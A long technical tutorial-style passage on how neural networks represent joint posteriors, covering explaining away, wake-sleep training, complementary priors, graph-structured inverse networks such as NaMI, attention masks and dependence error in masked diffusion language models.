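*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) illustrates the same effect with a house that jumps. An earthquake and a truck hitting the house are independent and rare, each with odds of e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000). The house has an even chance of jumping if only one of them happens, and odds of e⁻²⁰ if neither does. Once the house has jumped, each cause has a probability of almost exactly one half, but almost all of the joint probability lies on "earthquake only" and "truck only". A factorised output would spread the probability evenly over all four combinations and lose almost one bit, the maximum mutual information between two binary variables.

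The reversed collider also fails to represent the independence of the causes. Suppose one hidden unit estimates A from X and another estimates B. Both output 0.526 when X = 1 and zero when X = 0, so their activations are always identical. Their multi-information across the data is 0.70 bits, although A and B have none. Any two features of X that vary have this same multi-information, because X has only two values and either feature is enough to determine which one occurred.

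Sampling A and B separately from the two outputs doesn't restore the independence either. Both samples would equal 1 in 5.3% of cases, whereas A and B occur together in 1%. Only sampling from the true joint distribution given X would reproduce the 1% rate. So a correlation between two features of a network is weak evidence that the causes they track are correlated, because it may arise from both features depending on the same ambiguous observation. If the observation contained a separate, clear sign of each cause, the estimates would follow A and B closely and most of the correlation would disappear.

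### Factorised recognition in the Helmholtz machine

Explaining away became a practical obstacle when researchers tried to train networks that generate data from hidden causes. In *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*, Hinton distinguishes inference, which estimates the states of the unobserved variables, from learning, which adjusts the interactions between variables to make the network more likely to generate the observed data. Learning usually depends on inference, because improving the network's model of how hidden causes produce an observation requires an estimate of those causes.

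Dayan, Hinton and colleagues note in *The Helmholtz Machine* that most generative models can produce each pattern in exponentially many ways, so maximising the probability of the data exactly is intractable. Their machine has two sets of connections. In *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan and Hinton describe the top-down connections as building a probability model of the input and the bottom-up connections as building an inverse to that model. The bottom-up part is an inference network in the sense used here, although the early papers call it a recognition network.

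Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, train the two sets of connections in alternation.

- In the wake phase, the recognition connections take a real observation and choose states for the hidden units, layer by layer. The generative connections then learn to reconstruct each layer from the one above.
- In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce an artificial observation from the top down. Because the hidden states behind it are known, the recognition connections can learn to recover them.

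The recognition network samples the units of a layer independently, given the layer below. A layer of n binary units then needs n probabilities instead of 2ⁿ − 1, but the network cannot represent explaining away. Hinton and colleagues call this "a potentially very serious limitation" and argue that training compensates for it. Their objective is the average number of bits needed to describe an observation x by way of its hidden representation z:

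$$L(x) = -\log p(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

Here p is the generative model and q is the recognition network. The second term penalises inaccurate inference. The wake phase can reduce this penalty by changing the generative model, so between two models that fit the data equally well, it tends to favour the one whose true posterior (the distribution of the hidden variables given the observation) is closer to factorised.

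Generator 2 shows how this preference can lead to a wrong interpretation. When X = 1, no factorised q can match the true posterior. The best q under this objective treats A as certain and leaves B at its base rate of 0.1 (or the reverse), with a penalty of 0.93 bits. Averaged over all observations, the objective for the true generator is therefore 0.18 bits higher than −log p(x). A model with a single cause, present 19% of the time and always equal to X, gives exactly the same distribution of X with no penalty. It therefore scores better than the true generator, even though two causes produced the data.

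This example is extreme because no one could infer two causes from a single binary observation. With richer observations, the rival would usually fit the data worse, and training would have to balance the worse fit against the penalty. Still, a hidden unit learned by Hinton and colleagues' method may have its role partly because that role suits factorised inference.

Their evidence that the compensation works comes from images of bars on a 4 × 4 grid. The generator first chooses vertical or horizontal bars, then decides separately whether each bar of that orientation is present. After two million examples, a network with eight units in its first hidden layer and one in its second had learned almost exactly the right distribution, with a penalty of only 0.08 bits. But the problem involves little explaining away, because an image usually reveals which bars produced it, so the correct generator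 already has a nearly factorised posterior. On 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, ten networks trained in this way, one per digit, misclassified 4.8% of test images, compared with at least 5.6% for a single supervised network. The networks therefore classified well with factorised recognition, but this doesn't establish whether their hidden units corresponded to the causes of the images.

A further weakness of the sleep phase is that it minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p‖q), which in Generator 2 leads to the product of the separate probabilities. Sampling from that product sometimes gives "neither" for an observation with X = 1. Since "neither" cannot produce X = 1, the description length L becomes infinite, though it would only be large in a network with finite weights. Hinton, Osindero and Teh call the general problem mode averaging, because the recognition network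 mixes incompatible explanations. Their later version of the algorithm starts the sleep phase near representations of real data, which lets the network settle on one good explanation and ignore another.

### Priors that cancel explaining away

The 2006 paper takes a different approach, which is to choose the distribution of the causes so that the true posterior factorises. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(A, B \mid X) \propto p(X \mid A, B)\,p(A, B).$$

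In Generator 2 the prior p(A, B) is a product, and the likelihood p(X given A, B) makes the causes compete. A *complementary prior* contains the opposite correlation and cancels the competition exactly. Not every likelihood allows one. If all probabilities are positive, Hinton, Osindero and Teh prove that the likelihood must have the form

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{\Omega(z)} \exp\Big(\sum_j \Phi_j(x, z_j) + \beta(x)\Big),$$

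where each function Φⱼ involves only one hidden variable and Ω(z) makes the probabilities sum to one. The complementary prior is then proportional to Ω(z) times a freely chosen factor for each hidden variable. For a binary observation with two binary causes, the condition means that each cause multiplies the odds of X = 1 by a fixed amount, whether or not the other is present.

A softened version of Generator 2 satisfies this condition. The odds of X = 1 are 1 to 3 without any cause, and each cause multiplies them by nine.

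| A | B | P(X = 1 given A and B) | A complementary prior | Independent causes, equally frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.519 | 0.479 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.173 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.173 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.135 | 0.095 |

Under the complementary prior, all four combinations are equally likely given X = 1, so the causes are independent and each has probability 0.5. They are also independent given X = 0, each with probability 0.1. A factorised output is therefore exact. With the independent causes in the last column, "both" has probability 0.172 given X = 1, whereas the product of the separate probabilities is 0.224.

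The cancellation works by making the causes positively correlated before anyone observes X, so that they occur together 13.5% of the time instead of 9.5%. If the real causes are independent, a model with this prior has exact inference but wrongly treats the causes as dependent. Generator 2 itself is a worse case, because its strict rule gives some outcomes zero probability, so the posterior factorises only if one of the causes never occurs without the other.

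Hinton, Osindero and Teh obtain complementary priors from an infinitely deep generative network in which every layer uses the same weights. The layers above each layer supply a prior that makes its units independent given the layer below. This network is equivalent to a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, which has one visible and one hidden layer, with undirected links between the layers and none within them. Its hidden units are independent given the visible units but generally dependent when the visible units are not observed, the reverse of what holds for independent causes with a common effect.

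The equivalence gives a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. The first step fits the bottom weights as though all the higher layers shared them, which makes inference exact. The second step freezes those weights and uses them to turn each observation into states of the first hidden layer. These states then become the data for fitting the next layer. With exact maximum-likelihood training and layers of equal size, each added layer is guaranteed not to lower a bound on the log probability of the data. The faster approximation used in practice does not have this guarantee.

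After fine-tuning, a network trained in this way had an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and about 1.5% for the best ordinary networks that did not use information about image geometry. But the factorisation does not stay exact during training. Once the higher layers have their own weights, the priors are no longer complementary, and Hinton, Osindero and Teh acknowledge that factorised inference in the lower layers becomes incorrect. The low error rate is evidence that the method finds useful weights, but not that the digits' causes have the independencies assumed at the start.

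### The direction of computation and the form of the output

None of these errors occurs because a network computes in one direction. In Generator 1, the false independence between the signals comes only from reading the inputs as root nodes, so the computation does not need to change. In Generator 2, the false independence comes from an output format with one probability per cause. More training or more hidden layers cannot remove it, because two separate probabilities cannot represent a dependence between the causes.

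A feed-forward network can output the correct joint distribution if it has the right outputs. For Generator 2, three are enough:

| Output | Value when X = 1 |
|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.526 |
| Probability of B if A is present | 0.1 |
| Probability of B if A is absent | 1 |

Multiplying along the two branches gives probabilities of 0.053 for "both", 0.474 for each cause alone and zero for "neither". These probabilities are all functions of X, so one forward pass can compute them together. The arrow from A to B is part of the distribution that the outputs describe, and it doesn't require a connection between the units that compute those outputs.

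The same is true for continuous variables. Let A, B and E be independent standard normal variables, and let X = A + B + E. Given X, A and B each have mean X/3 and variance 2/3, and their covariance is −1/3. A network that outputs only means and variances implies that A and B are independent given X. Adding the covariance as an output makes the joint distribution exact, and this output can be a constant because the covariance is the same for every X.

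A network can produce dependent samples in one pass if it receives a random number as an additional input. For Generator 2 with X = 1, let u be uniform between 0 and 1. The network sets A = 1 when u is below 0.526, and B = 1 when u is below 0.053 or at least 0.526. A and B then have the right joint distribution, and they are dependent because both are computed from u.

The practical difficulty is the number of outputs. Webb and colleagues note that in a standard variational autoencoder, which trains a generative model and an inference network together, an inverse graph without false independencies needs an arrow between every pair of hidden variables. For 30 binary causes, an unrestricted table has 2³⁰ − 1 free probabilities, more than a billion, for each observation, while a factorised output has 30. Between these extremes, a network can predict the causes in sequence, each conditioned on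 the earlier ones, or use a mixture of several factorised distributions. Each format allows some dependencies and excludes others, so anyone checking the assumptions in a joint prediction has to look at the format of its outputs.

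## Building a network whose connections respect a known graph

A feed-forward network can output a joint posterior as a sequence of predictions, each conditioned on some of the earlier ones. The result is exact only if every prediction is conditioned on the right variables. Anyone who knows the data graph can use it to work out which variables those are.

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe the target as an *inverse factorisation*, a graph over the same variables in which the observations x have no parents:

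$$p(x, z) = p(x) \prod_{i} p(z_i \mid \mathrm{Pa}'(z_i)).$$

Here Pa′(zᵢ) are the parents of the hidden variable zᵢ in the new graph. These parents may include observations and other hidden variables. Each factor in the product is a *stochastic inverse*, which we can fit to samples from the data graph using a table, a regression or a neural network. Drawing from the factors in order gives a joint sample of the causes of an observation.

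### Where reversing the arrows goes wrong

Stuhlmüller and colleagues add the hidden variables to the inverse one at a time, starting with those closest to the observations. Each new variable's parents are a minimal set of nodes already in the inverse that d-separates it from the rest. This rule creates no false independencies among the hidden variables, because it drops a parent only if the data graph shows it to be irrelevant.

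Paige and Wood (2016), in *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*, use a simpler rule based on the *Markov blanket*, which consists of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given its whole blanket, a variable is independent of all others. When Paige and Wood add a variable to the inverse, they make its parents the members of its blanket that are already in the inverse. They present this as the 2013 method, and Webb and colleagues attribute it to Stuhlmüller when they criticise it, but the 2013 algorithm as printed uses the d-separation rule and does not contain the error.

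The error appears in the tree from the previous section, D ← B ← A → C → E, with D and E observed. Both rules add C, then B, then A.

| Hidden variable | Parents under the Markov-blanket rule | Parents under the d-separation rule |
|---|---|---|
| C | E | D, E |
| B | D | C, D |
| A | B, C | B, C |

The Markov blanket of B is {A, D}, but A is not yet in the inverse, so only D becomes a parent of B. The Markov-blanket rule therefore makes the same mistake here as reversing the arrows. With the earlier probabilities and the observations D = 1 and E = 0, the d-separation rule gives C = 1 a probability of 0.256. B = 1 then has probability 0.976 if C = 1 and 0.664 if C = 0. Averaging over C gives B = 1 the correct probability of 0.744 instead of 0.9.

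Paige and Wood prove that their rule preserves dependencies, but only for three variables that each share an arrow with at least one of the other two. Their proof does not cover the dependence between B and C given D and E.

The harm from a false independence depends on how the inverse is used. Paige and Wood use it to propose samples, which they reweight by the true model, and Stuhlmüller and colleagues use it to make proposals that they then accept or reject. In both cases, a false independence wastes samples but does not bias the answer in the long run. An inference network that simply outputs its posterior has no such correction. In a test with 120 binary variables, Stuhlmüller and colleagues found that proposing up to 20 variables at once did worse than resampling one variable at a time when the inverses had little training, but better after more training.

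### The NaMI algorithm, step by step

Webb and colleagues' algorithm, NaMI ("Natural Minimal I-map generator"), imitates *variable elimination*, a method of exact inference that removes variables one at a time. To remove a variable, the method multiplies all the factors that contain it and sums over its values. This leaves a new factor that contains all of the variable's remaining neighbours. NaMI only tracks which variables would appear together in a factor, without doing the arithmetic.

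The example is a textbook graph about a student. The difficulty of a course (D) and the student's intelligence (I) influence the grade (G), and intelligence also influences a test score (S). The grade influences a recommendation letter (L), the score and the letter influence whether the student gets a job (J), and the grade and the job influence the student's happiness (H). J and H are the observations.

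1. *Moralise* the graph: remove the arrowheads and join every two variables that share a child. This adds the edges D–I, S–L and G–J.
2. List the hidden variables whose hidden parents are all gone, and choose the one whose elimination would add the fewest edges. This is the *min-fill* rule.
3. Simulate the elimination by joining all of the variable's remaining neighbours to one another.
4. Make those neighbours the variable's parents in the inverse, and return to step 2 until no hidden variables remain.

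| Round | Candidates | Eliminated | Edges added | Parents in the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, I | D | None | I, G |
| 2 | I | I | G–S | G, S |
| 3 | G, S | S | None | G, L, J |
| 4 | G | G | L–H | L, J, H |
| 5 | L | L | None | J, H |

In round 1, eliminating I would have meant joining S to both D and G, so min-fill chooses D. In round 3, eliminating G would have added two edges and eliminating S adds none. Reading the table from the bottom gives the order of prediction:

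$$q(z \mid x) = q(L \mid J, H)\; q(G \mid L, J, H)\; q(S \mid G, L, J)\; q(I \mid G, S)\; q(D \mid I, G).$$

This inverse has 12 arrows into hidden variables, whereas a fully connected one has 20.

With the same order, the Markov-blanket rule gives the same graph without G → S and H → L, the two edges that the simulation had to add. The rule always omits such edges because a variable's Markov blanket is its set of neighbours after moralisation, which makes the rule equivalent to NaMI without step 3. In the example, it would predict the letter from the job alone. But of two students with jobs, the happier one probably had the better grade and therefore the stronger letter.

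Webb and colleagues prove that NaMI always produces an inverse that is *natural* and "minimally faithful", by which they mean a minimal I-map. The proof starts from the chain rule, in which every hidden variable depends on all the observations and on all the hidden variables eliminated after it. When a variable is eliminated, its remaining neighbours separate it from the other remaining variables, so its other parents can be removed. These neighbours are also the smallest set that separates it, so removing another arrow would imply an independence that does not hold.

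"Natural" refers to the order of the predictions, which depends on the algorithm's mode. The *topological* mode, traced above, eliminates causes before their effects, so the inverse predicts effects first and works back to the root causes. The *reverse topological* mode eliminates effects first, so the inverse predicts the root causes directly from the observations and then fills in the variables between. On the student graph the reverse mode needs 15 arrows instead of 12, but on large trees it needs fewer. Webb and colleagues say that there is no general rule for telling in advance which mode is more compact. The inversion takes little compute compared with training a network, so one can run both modes and keep the smaller result.

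### From the inverse to a network

The simplest construction trains a separate feed-forward network for each factor. A factor can still be wrong even if the graph's arrows are correct. For example, if the true distribution of D given I and G has two peaks, a network that outputs a normal distribution cannot match it, however large the network is.

A single network can also compute all the factors if a *mask*, a fixed pattern of zeros in the weight matrices, removes the forbidden connections. Paige and Wood adapt a design called MADE, which gives each hidden unit a number k and lets it receive only the observations and the first k hidden variables in the order of prediction. The output for each variable then depends only on earlier ones. This enforces an order but removes no other arrows, so Webb and colleagues replace the numbers with sets of variables:

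- each input has the set containing only its own variable;
- each output has the set of its variable's parents in the inverse;
- each hidden unit has some subset of a parent set;
- a connection exists only if the lower unit's set is contained in the higher unit's set.

Every path from an input to an output then starts at one of that output's parents. The paper does this for trees and leaves other graphs to later work.

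The outputs of a network built this way correspond to named variables because the designer assigned them, but the hidden units do not. The mask limits which inputs a hidden unit can depend on, and training determines what the unit computes within that limit.

### Missing arrows and surplus arrows

Webb and colleagues measured the effect of missing arrows by training a variational autoencoder on MNIST with 30 hidden variables, each a relaxed Bernoulli (a continuous version of an on-off variable). In a standard variational autoencoder like this one, only a fully connected inverse avoids false independencies. They compared this inverse with a factorised one at ten matched network sizes, keeping the generative network the same size and training for 1,000 epochs.

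The fully connected inverse did better at every size, both on the training objective, which is a lower bound on the log probability of the data, and on a more accurate estimate of that log probability. As the inference networks grew, the gap between the bound and the estimate shrank for the fully connected inverse and widened for the factorised one, so extra capacity did not compensate for the missing arrows.

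Other experiments used data graphs in the form of a binary tree. In each tree, a variable equals a fixed multiple of its parent plus normal noise, and only the leaves are observed. The exact posterior has a formula, so Webb and colleagues could measure how far each network was from it. A tree of depth 5 has 15 hidden variables and 16 leaves. The inverses they compared differ greatly in size:

| Inverse of the depth-5 tree | Arrows into hidden variables | False independencies |
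|---|---|---|
| Markov-blanket rule | 30 | Yes |
| NaMI, reverse topological mode | 78 | No |
| NaMI, topological mode | 135 | No |
| Fully connected | 345 | No |

Each inference network had about 160,000 parameters, and the results are averages over ten runs. The network with false independencies could not recover the posterior, and its results varied more between runs. Among the other three, those with fewer arrows learned faster, but the topological mode reached a better final solution than the more compact reverse mode. Webb and colleagues suspect that the architecture caused this, because the topological mode used a single masked network and the reverse mode used a separate network for each variable. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the mode.

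Webb and colleagues also isolated the effect of surplus arrows. On a tree of depth 4, they compared NaMI's topological inverse, which has 35 arrows, with versions that had 12 or 16 more. All three had nearly the same total capacity and could represent the exact posterior, but the more arrows a version had, the more slowly it learned early on and the worse its final result. They attribute this to surplus parents, which add no information once the true parents are known and so act as noisy inputs that the network has to learn to ignore.

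The same pattern appeared in a clustering model with 200 data points and three clusters. Once the properties of the clusters are known, each point's membership depends only on that point. An inverse network that uses this fact learned faster than a fully connected one with about the same number of parameters, and reached a better solution.

A missing arrow encodes a false independence, which can prevent a network of any size from representing the posterior. This follows from the mathematics, so it applies to any architecture. If a surplus arrow hides a true independence, the network can still represent the posterior, but learning it is harder. This second effect is an empirical result from 2018 on small networks with limited training, and it may be smaller for models with far more data.

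### Attention masks from a graph

Later work often puts the graph into a transformer's attention layers instead of into a list of factors. *Graphically Structured Diffusion Models* (Weilbach, Harvey and Wood, 2022) applies this approach to *diffusion models*, which generate a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Each variable in the data graph has its own position in the transformer. Two positions can exchange information in an attention layer only if an edge joins their variables, regardless of the edge's direction.

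This mask needs no inversion because it limits each layer rather than the whole network. In the tree above, evidence from E can reach B along the path E–C–A–B, which takes three attention layers. A two-layer network could not use E to update B in a single pass, so it would impose the same false independence as the Markov-blanket rule. Weilbach and colleagues therefore require enough layers for every output to depend on every input. They call the method "faithful structured attention", where "faithful" again means that the network can capture every dependence.

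The mask saves computation. Ordinary attention compares all pairs of n variables, whereas masked attention needs about n × m comparisons, where m is the largest number of positions a variable may attend to. For a binary tree with 31 variables, m is 4 (the variable itself, its parent and two children), which gives 124 comparisons instead of 961. Weilbach and colleagues report a saving that grows in proportion to n in three of their four experiments.

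They also recommend adding intermediate variables to the graph. In one task, the network must factor a 3 × 3 matrix into a 3 × 2 and a 2 × 3 matrix. The graph has nodes for the entries of all three matrices and for the 18 products of individual entries, so that each node has few neighbours. The network also trains on the values of those products, so the intermediate variables have known meanings.

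*Simulation-based inference* has adopted this approach. It estimates a scientific simulator's parameters from data when nobody can write down the probability of the data directly. *All-in-one simulation-based inference* (2024) introduced the Simformer, a diffusion transformer trained on parameters and data together. Once trained, it can sample any of the variables given any others, and a user can add an attention mask that reflects the simulator's dependency structure. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods for the same number of simulations, and a further gain in efficiency from the masks. According to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), the transformer's computation grows with the square of the input length, and masking can reduce that computation.

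Some recent work trains a network with more than one graph. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) trains a Simformer with an expert's graph a third of the time, the full joint distribution a third of the time, and masks for marginal distributions the rest of the time, so the network also learns to work without the expert's independence assumptions.

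A general-purpose mask may still leave out structure that matters. *Conditional Diffusion Models for Amortized Bayesian System Identification* (2026) studies systems that change over time and have fixed but unknown parameters, such as a spring's stiffness. It points out that the Simformer distinguishes only between parameters and data, with no separate role for hidden states, and that its design does not encode that a fixed parameter affects every time step.

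Some attention masks do not represent independence. *Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) uses a mask to hide some of the unknown quantities so that the network learns the distribution of the rest. The hidden quantities may still depend strongly on the others. Anyone inspecting a masked network therefore needs to know why a connection is missing before taking it to mean that quantities in the data are independent.

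### Choosing connections from data

When the data graph is unknown, dependency tests can suggest which connections to keep. Bengio and Bengio (1999), in *Modeling High-Dimensional Discrete Data with Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, put the variables in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. A lookup table for such a prediction needs a row for every combination of the earlier values, while the network's number of weights grows only with the square of the number of variables. They measure the dependence between each pair of variables and remove the connections for pairs below a threshold chosen by cross-validation. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods on held-out cases, so lower is better.

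| Data set | Variables | Fully connected network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 180 | 120.0 | 82.9 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 33.58 | 31.25 |
| Audiology | 69 | 17.39 | 16.37 |
| Soybean | 35 | 21.65 | 16.55 |

Pruning helped on all four data sets, which agrees with Webb and colleagues' later results on surplus arrows. But the connections that remain are not a reliable graph of the data, and Bengio and Bengio call the procedure "highly heuristic". If a variable records whether two fair coins differ, pairwise tests would remove its connections to both coins, because it is independent of each coin taken alone. A variable can also influence the prediction of another even if the test found no link between them. If X is paired with Y and Y with Z, X can influence the prediction of Z through the hidden units assigned to Y.

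In *Constructing Deep Neural Networks by Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues (2018) derive a network's whole layout from conditional independencies among its inputs. Their algorithm tests whether inputs are independent, first without conditioning, then conditioning on one other input, then on two, and so on. At each stage it splits the inputs into groups and adds hidden variables as common causes of the groups. It then inverts the graph, adds the class label as the final output and replaces each hidden variable with a layer of ordinary units.

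These layouts replaced the last layers of seven standard image classifiers. A version of AlexNet became 13.3 times smaller with no change in accuracy, and a version of VGG-16 became 7 times smaller and 0.29 percentage points more accurate. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.86 points. On small networks, the learned layouts also beat fully connected layers of the same depth and size.

The theory behind these layouts is weaker than the results. Rohekar and colleagues invert the graph by reversing every arrow and linking hidden variables that share a child. They claim that this preserves all dependencies, but the tree with A, B and C is a counterexample. B and C share a parent but no child, so the inversion doesn't link them and they become independent given D and E. In the final graph, the label is an effect of A, so conditioning on it makes B and C dependent again, but the label is unknown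 at prediction time.

In the published NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer asked why independencies among the inputs should matter when every input is observed at prediction time. Another objected that the experiments mostly replaced only the last layers. The smaller networks show that the layouts are efficient, but not that each hidden layer represents a cause of the images.

### Penalties instead of missing connections

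A training penalty can encourage an independence without removing any connections. Rabaey, De Boom and Demeester (2022), in *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy*, train one network to predict any variables in a medical model from any others. For each independence "X and Y given A" that the graph implies, they compare the network's predictions of X for two values of Y, with A held fixed:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\hat{p}(X = x_j \mid A, Y = y) - \hat{p}(X = x_j \mid A, Y = y')\Big)^2,$$

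where n is the number of values X can take. In Generator 1, the two signals are independent given C. If a network predicted X₁ = 1 with probability 0.92 when X₂ = 1 and 0.84 when X₂ = 0, with C = 1 both times, the penalty would be 0.0064. An alternative method replaces the value of Y with a random one whenever the graph implies that it is irrelevant, so that the network learns to ignore it.

The test case, a small model of lung disease with seven binary variables, implies 191 such independencies. Both methods made the network more accurate, mainly on rare combinations of evidence. With small training sets, the network had a lower average error over all 2,059 possible queries than a Bayesian network with the correct graph. The Bayesian network remained more accurate when the queries reflected how often each combination occurs.

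A mask guarantees the independencies for every input and every setting of the weights. A network trained with a penalty instead satisfies them only approximately, and mainly for inputs like those in its training data, so anyone relying on them has to test the trained network.

### The cost of exact inference

Variable elimination takes a lot of computation when it creates large factors. A *clique* is a set of variables in which every pair is joined, and the largest clique that forms during elimination determines the size of the largest factor. The *treewidth* of a graph is one less than the size of this clique under the best order of elimination. Stuhlmüller and colleagues' network of 120 binary variables has treewidth 15, so even the best order produces a factor over 16 variables, with 65,536 entries. This is manageable, but each additional unit of treewidth doubles the number of entries.

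A feed-forward network can imitate any fixed run of variable elimination, because the run is a sequence of sums, products and divisions. If the treewidth stays small as the number of variables grows, a network of polynomial size can therefore compute the exact probability of each hidden variable. The number of arrows in an inverse can be a misleading guide to how large the network must be. In the depth-5 tree, the reverse mode makes all 16 leaves parents of the root, so a lookup table for the root would need 65,536 rows if the variables were binary. But a network can combine the evidence from pairs of leaves, then pairs of those results, and reach the root after 15 small calculations.

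The calculation can also be shallow. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) gives an elimination schedule for trees that removes at least a quarter of the remaining variables in each round, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the tree's size.

Graphs with many causes of the same observation are much harder. With 30 binary causes of one image, moralisation puts all 30 into a single clique, so eliminating any one of them creates a factor over all the others. The data graph can also be dense when the contact network is sparse. *Backward and Forward Inference in Interacting Independent-Cascade Processes* (2023) studies processes that spread from node to node, and notes that the graph of the inference problem has many loops even if the contact network has none. The paper describes exact inference in its model as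 NP-hard and develops an approximate method for large cases.

A standard type of construction shows why no architecture is likely to avoid the problem in general. Let n hidden fair coins represent the true-or-false variables in a logical formula, and let observed switches select which clauses the formula contains. Let S be the event that the coins satisfy every selected clause, and let U be an independent event with probability 4⁻ⁿ. The network's input is the switch settings and the fact that at least one of S and U occurred, and its output must be the probability of S given that input.

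If no assignment satisfies the formula, S is impossible and the answer is 0. If at least one does, S has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ before the observation, which is far more than U, so the answer is at least

$$\frac{2^{-n}}{2^{-n} + 4^{-n}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-n}},$$

or more than 0.99 for n = 7. Even a rough estimate of this probability would therefore reveal whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. If networks of polynomial size could do this for every n, then every problem in NP would have circuits of polynomial size, and most complexity theorists believe that this is false.

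This worst-case result requires a good answer for every setting of the switches. Training minimises the average loss over the observations that occur, and many of these are easy because they leave little doubt about the causes. A network can have a low average loss and still be badly wrong about rare, ambiguous observations. An inverse with the right arrows can represent the exact posterior if its factors are powerful enough, but for a dense data graph those factors may have to be exponentially large.

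## Checking what is assumed when one pass predicts several things

Many networks predict several quantities at once. A network that reads chest scans may output a separate probability for each of a dozen conditions. The outputs can share every hidden unit, but the joint prediction they imply is still a product:

$$q(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i(y_i \mid x).$$

This factorised output implies that the quantities are independent given the input. If they are not, ordinary training cannot correct the error, because the loss is a sum of one cross-entropy per output and depends only on how each quantity individually relates to the input. If two datasets have the same individual relationships but differ in how the quantities vary together given the input, they have the same optimal network.

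The assumption does harm only when the input leaves at least two of the quantities uncertain. Photographs of beaches usually contain the sea, but this correlation doesn't matter if each photograph clearly shows whether each is present.

### Model error and dependence error

For a fixed input x, let p be the true joint distribution of the outputs and let pᵢ be its marginals, the true distributions of the outputs taken one at a time. Multiplying and dividing by the product of the marginals splits the divergence from p to q into two sums:

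$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_i p_i(y_i \mid x)} + \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log \frac{\prod_i p_i(y_i \mid x)}{\prod_i q_i(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the multi-information of the outputs given x. In the second, the logarithm turns the products into a sum of terms that each involve a single output, so each term needs only that output's marginal. The result is

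$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{T(Y_1, \ldots, Y_n \mid x)}_{\text{dependence error}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026) use these names for the two parts in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* and credit the split to Ben-Hamu and colleagues. Only the model error contains q. A network with perfect marginals has no model error, so its total error is exactly the multi-information. The 0.75 bits that Generator 2 lost when X = 1 were all dependence error.

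*Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must fill in two missing words after "He is from", where the plausible answers include "San Diego" and "New York". Suppose these are the only answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A network with perfect marginals gives "San" 0.6 and "New" 0.4 for the first word, and "Diego" 0.6 and "York" 0.4 for the second.

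| Words | True probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| New York | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| San York | 0 | 0.24 |
| New Diego | 0 | 0.24 |

Sampling the words separately produces a nonexistent place 48% of the time, and the dependence error is 0.97 bits. If the network wrongly gave "San" and "Diego" a probability of 0.7 each, the model error would add 0.07 bits. Further training could remove the model error but not the dependence error.

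For two yes-or-no outputs, one can check for remaining dependence on held-out data by subtracting each prediction from its outcome (1 or 0), multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products over the dataset. If the marginals are right, this average estimates the mean covariance that remains given the input. In Generator 2 it would be −0.043, which is how often A and B occur together minus how often the factorised output implies they do. Marginals that are wrong in related ways can also produce a clearly nonzero average, so it helps to check the calibration of each output first. An average near zero is weaker evidence, since positive covariances for some inputs can cancel negative ones for others.

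### The chain rule and its cost

An *autoregressive* model predicts each quantity from the input and all the earlier quantities, as most language models do with tokens. This form asserts no false independence, so its error has no dependence term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\,\|\,q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

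The expectation is over the true earlier values. Any order works in principle, although a real network may learn some orders more easily than others.

Conditioning each token on the earlier ones makes generation slow. During training, a transformer can compute all n terms in one pass, because the training text already contains the earlier tokens. During generation, it must produce each token before it can condition later ones on it, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

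A model can also generate in groups, treating the tokens within a group as independent given everything generated so far. The dependence error is then the sum over groups of the multi-information within each group, given the earlier groups, averaged over their values. The grouping matters as much as the number of passes. If the three variables of Generator 1 were tokens, a model with perfect marginals at every step would have these errors:

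| Order | Passes | Dependence error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in any order | 3 | 0 |
| C, then both signals | 2 | 0 |
| Both signals, then C | 2 | 0.32 |
| C with one signal, then the other signal | 2 | 0.53 |
| All three together | 1 | 1.06 |

Generating the common cause first makes the signals independent, so the model saves a pass at no cost.

### Masked diffusion language models

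*Masked diffusion language models* generate text in groups of this kind. Training hides a random subset of a text's tokens, and the network learns to predict each hidden token from the visible ones. Generation starts with every position of the answer hidden. Each pass gives a distribution for every hidden position, the sampler fills in some of those positions, and this repeats until none are hidden. Two openly available examples are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

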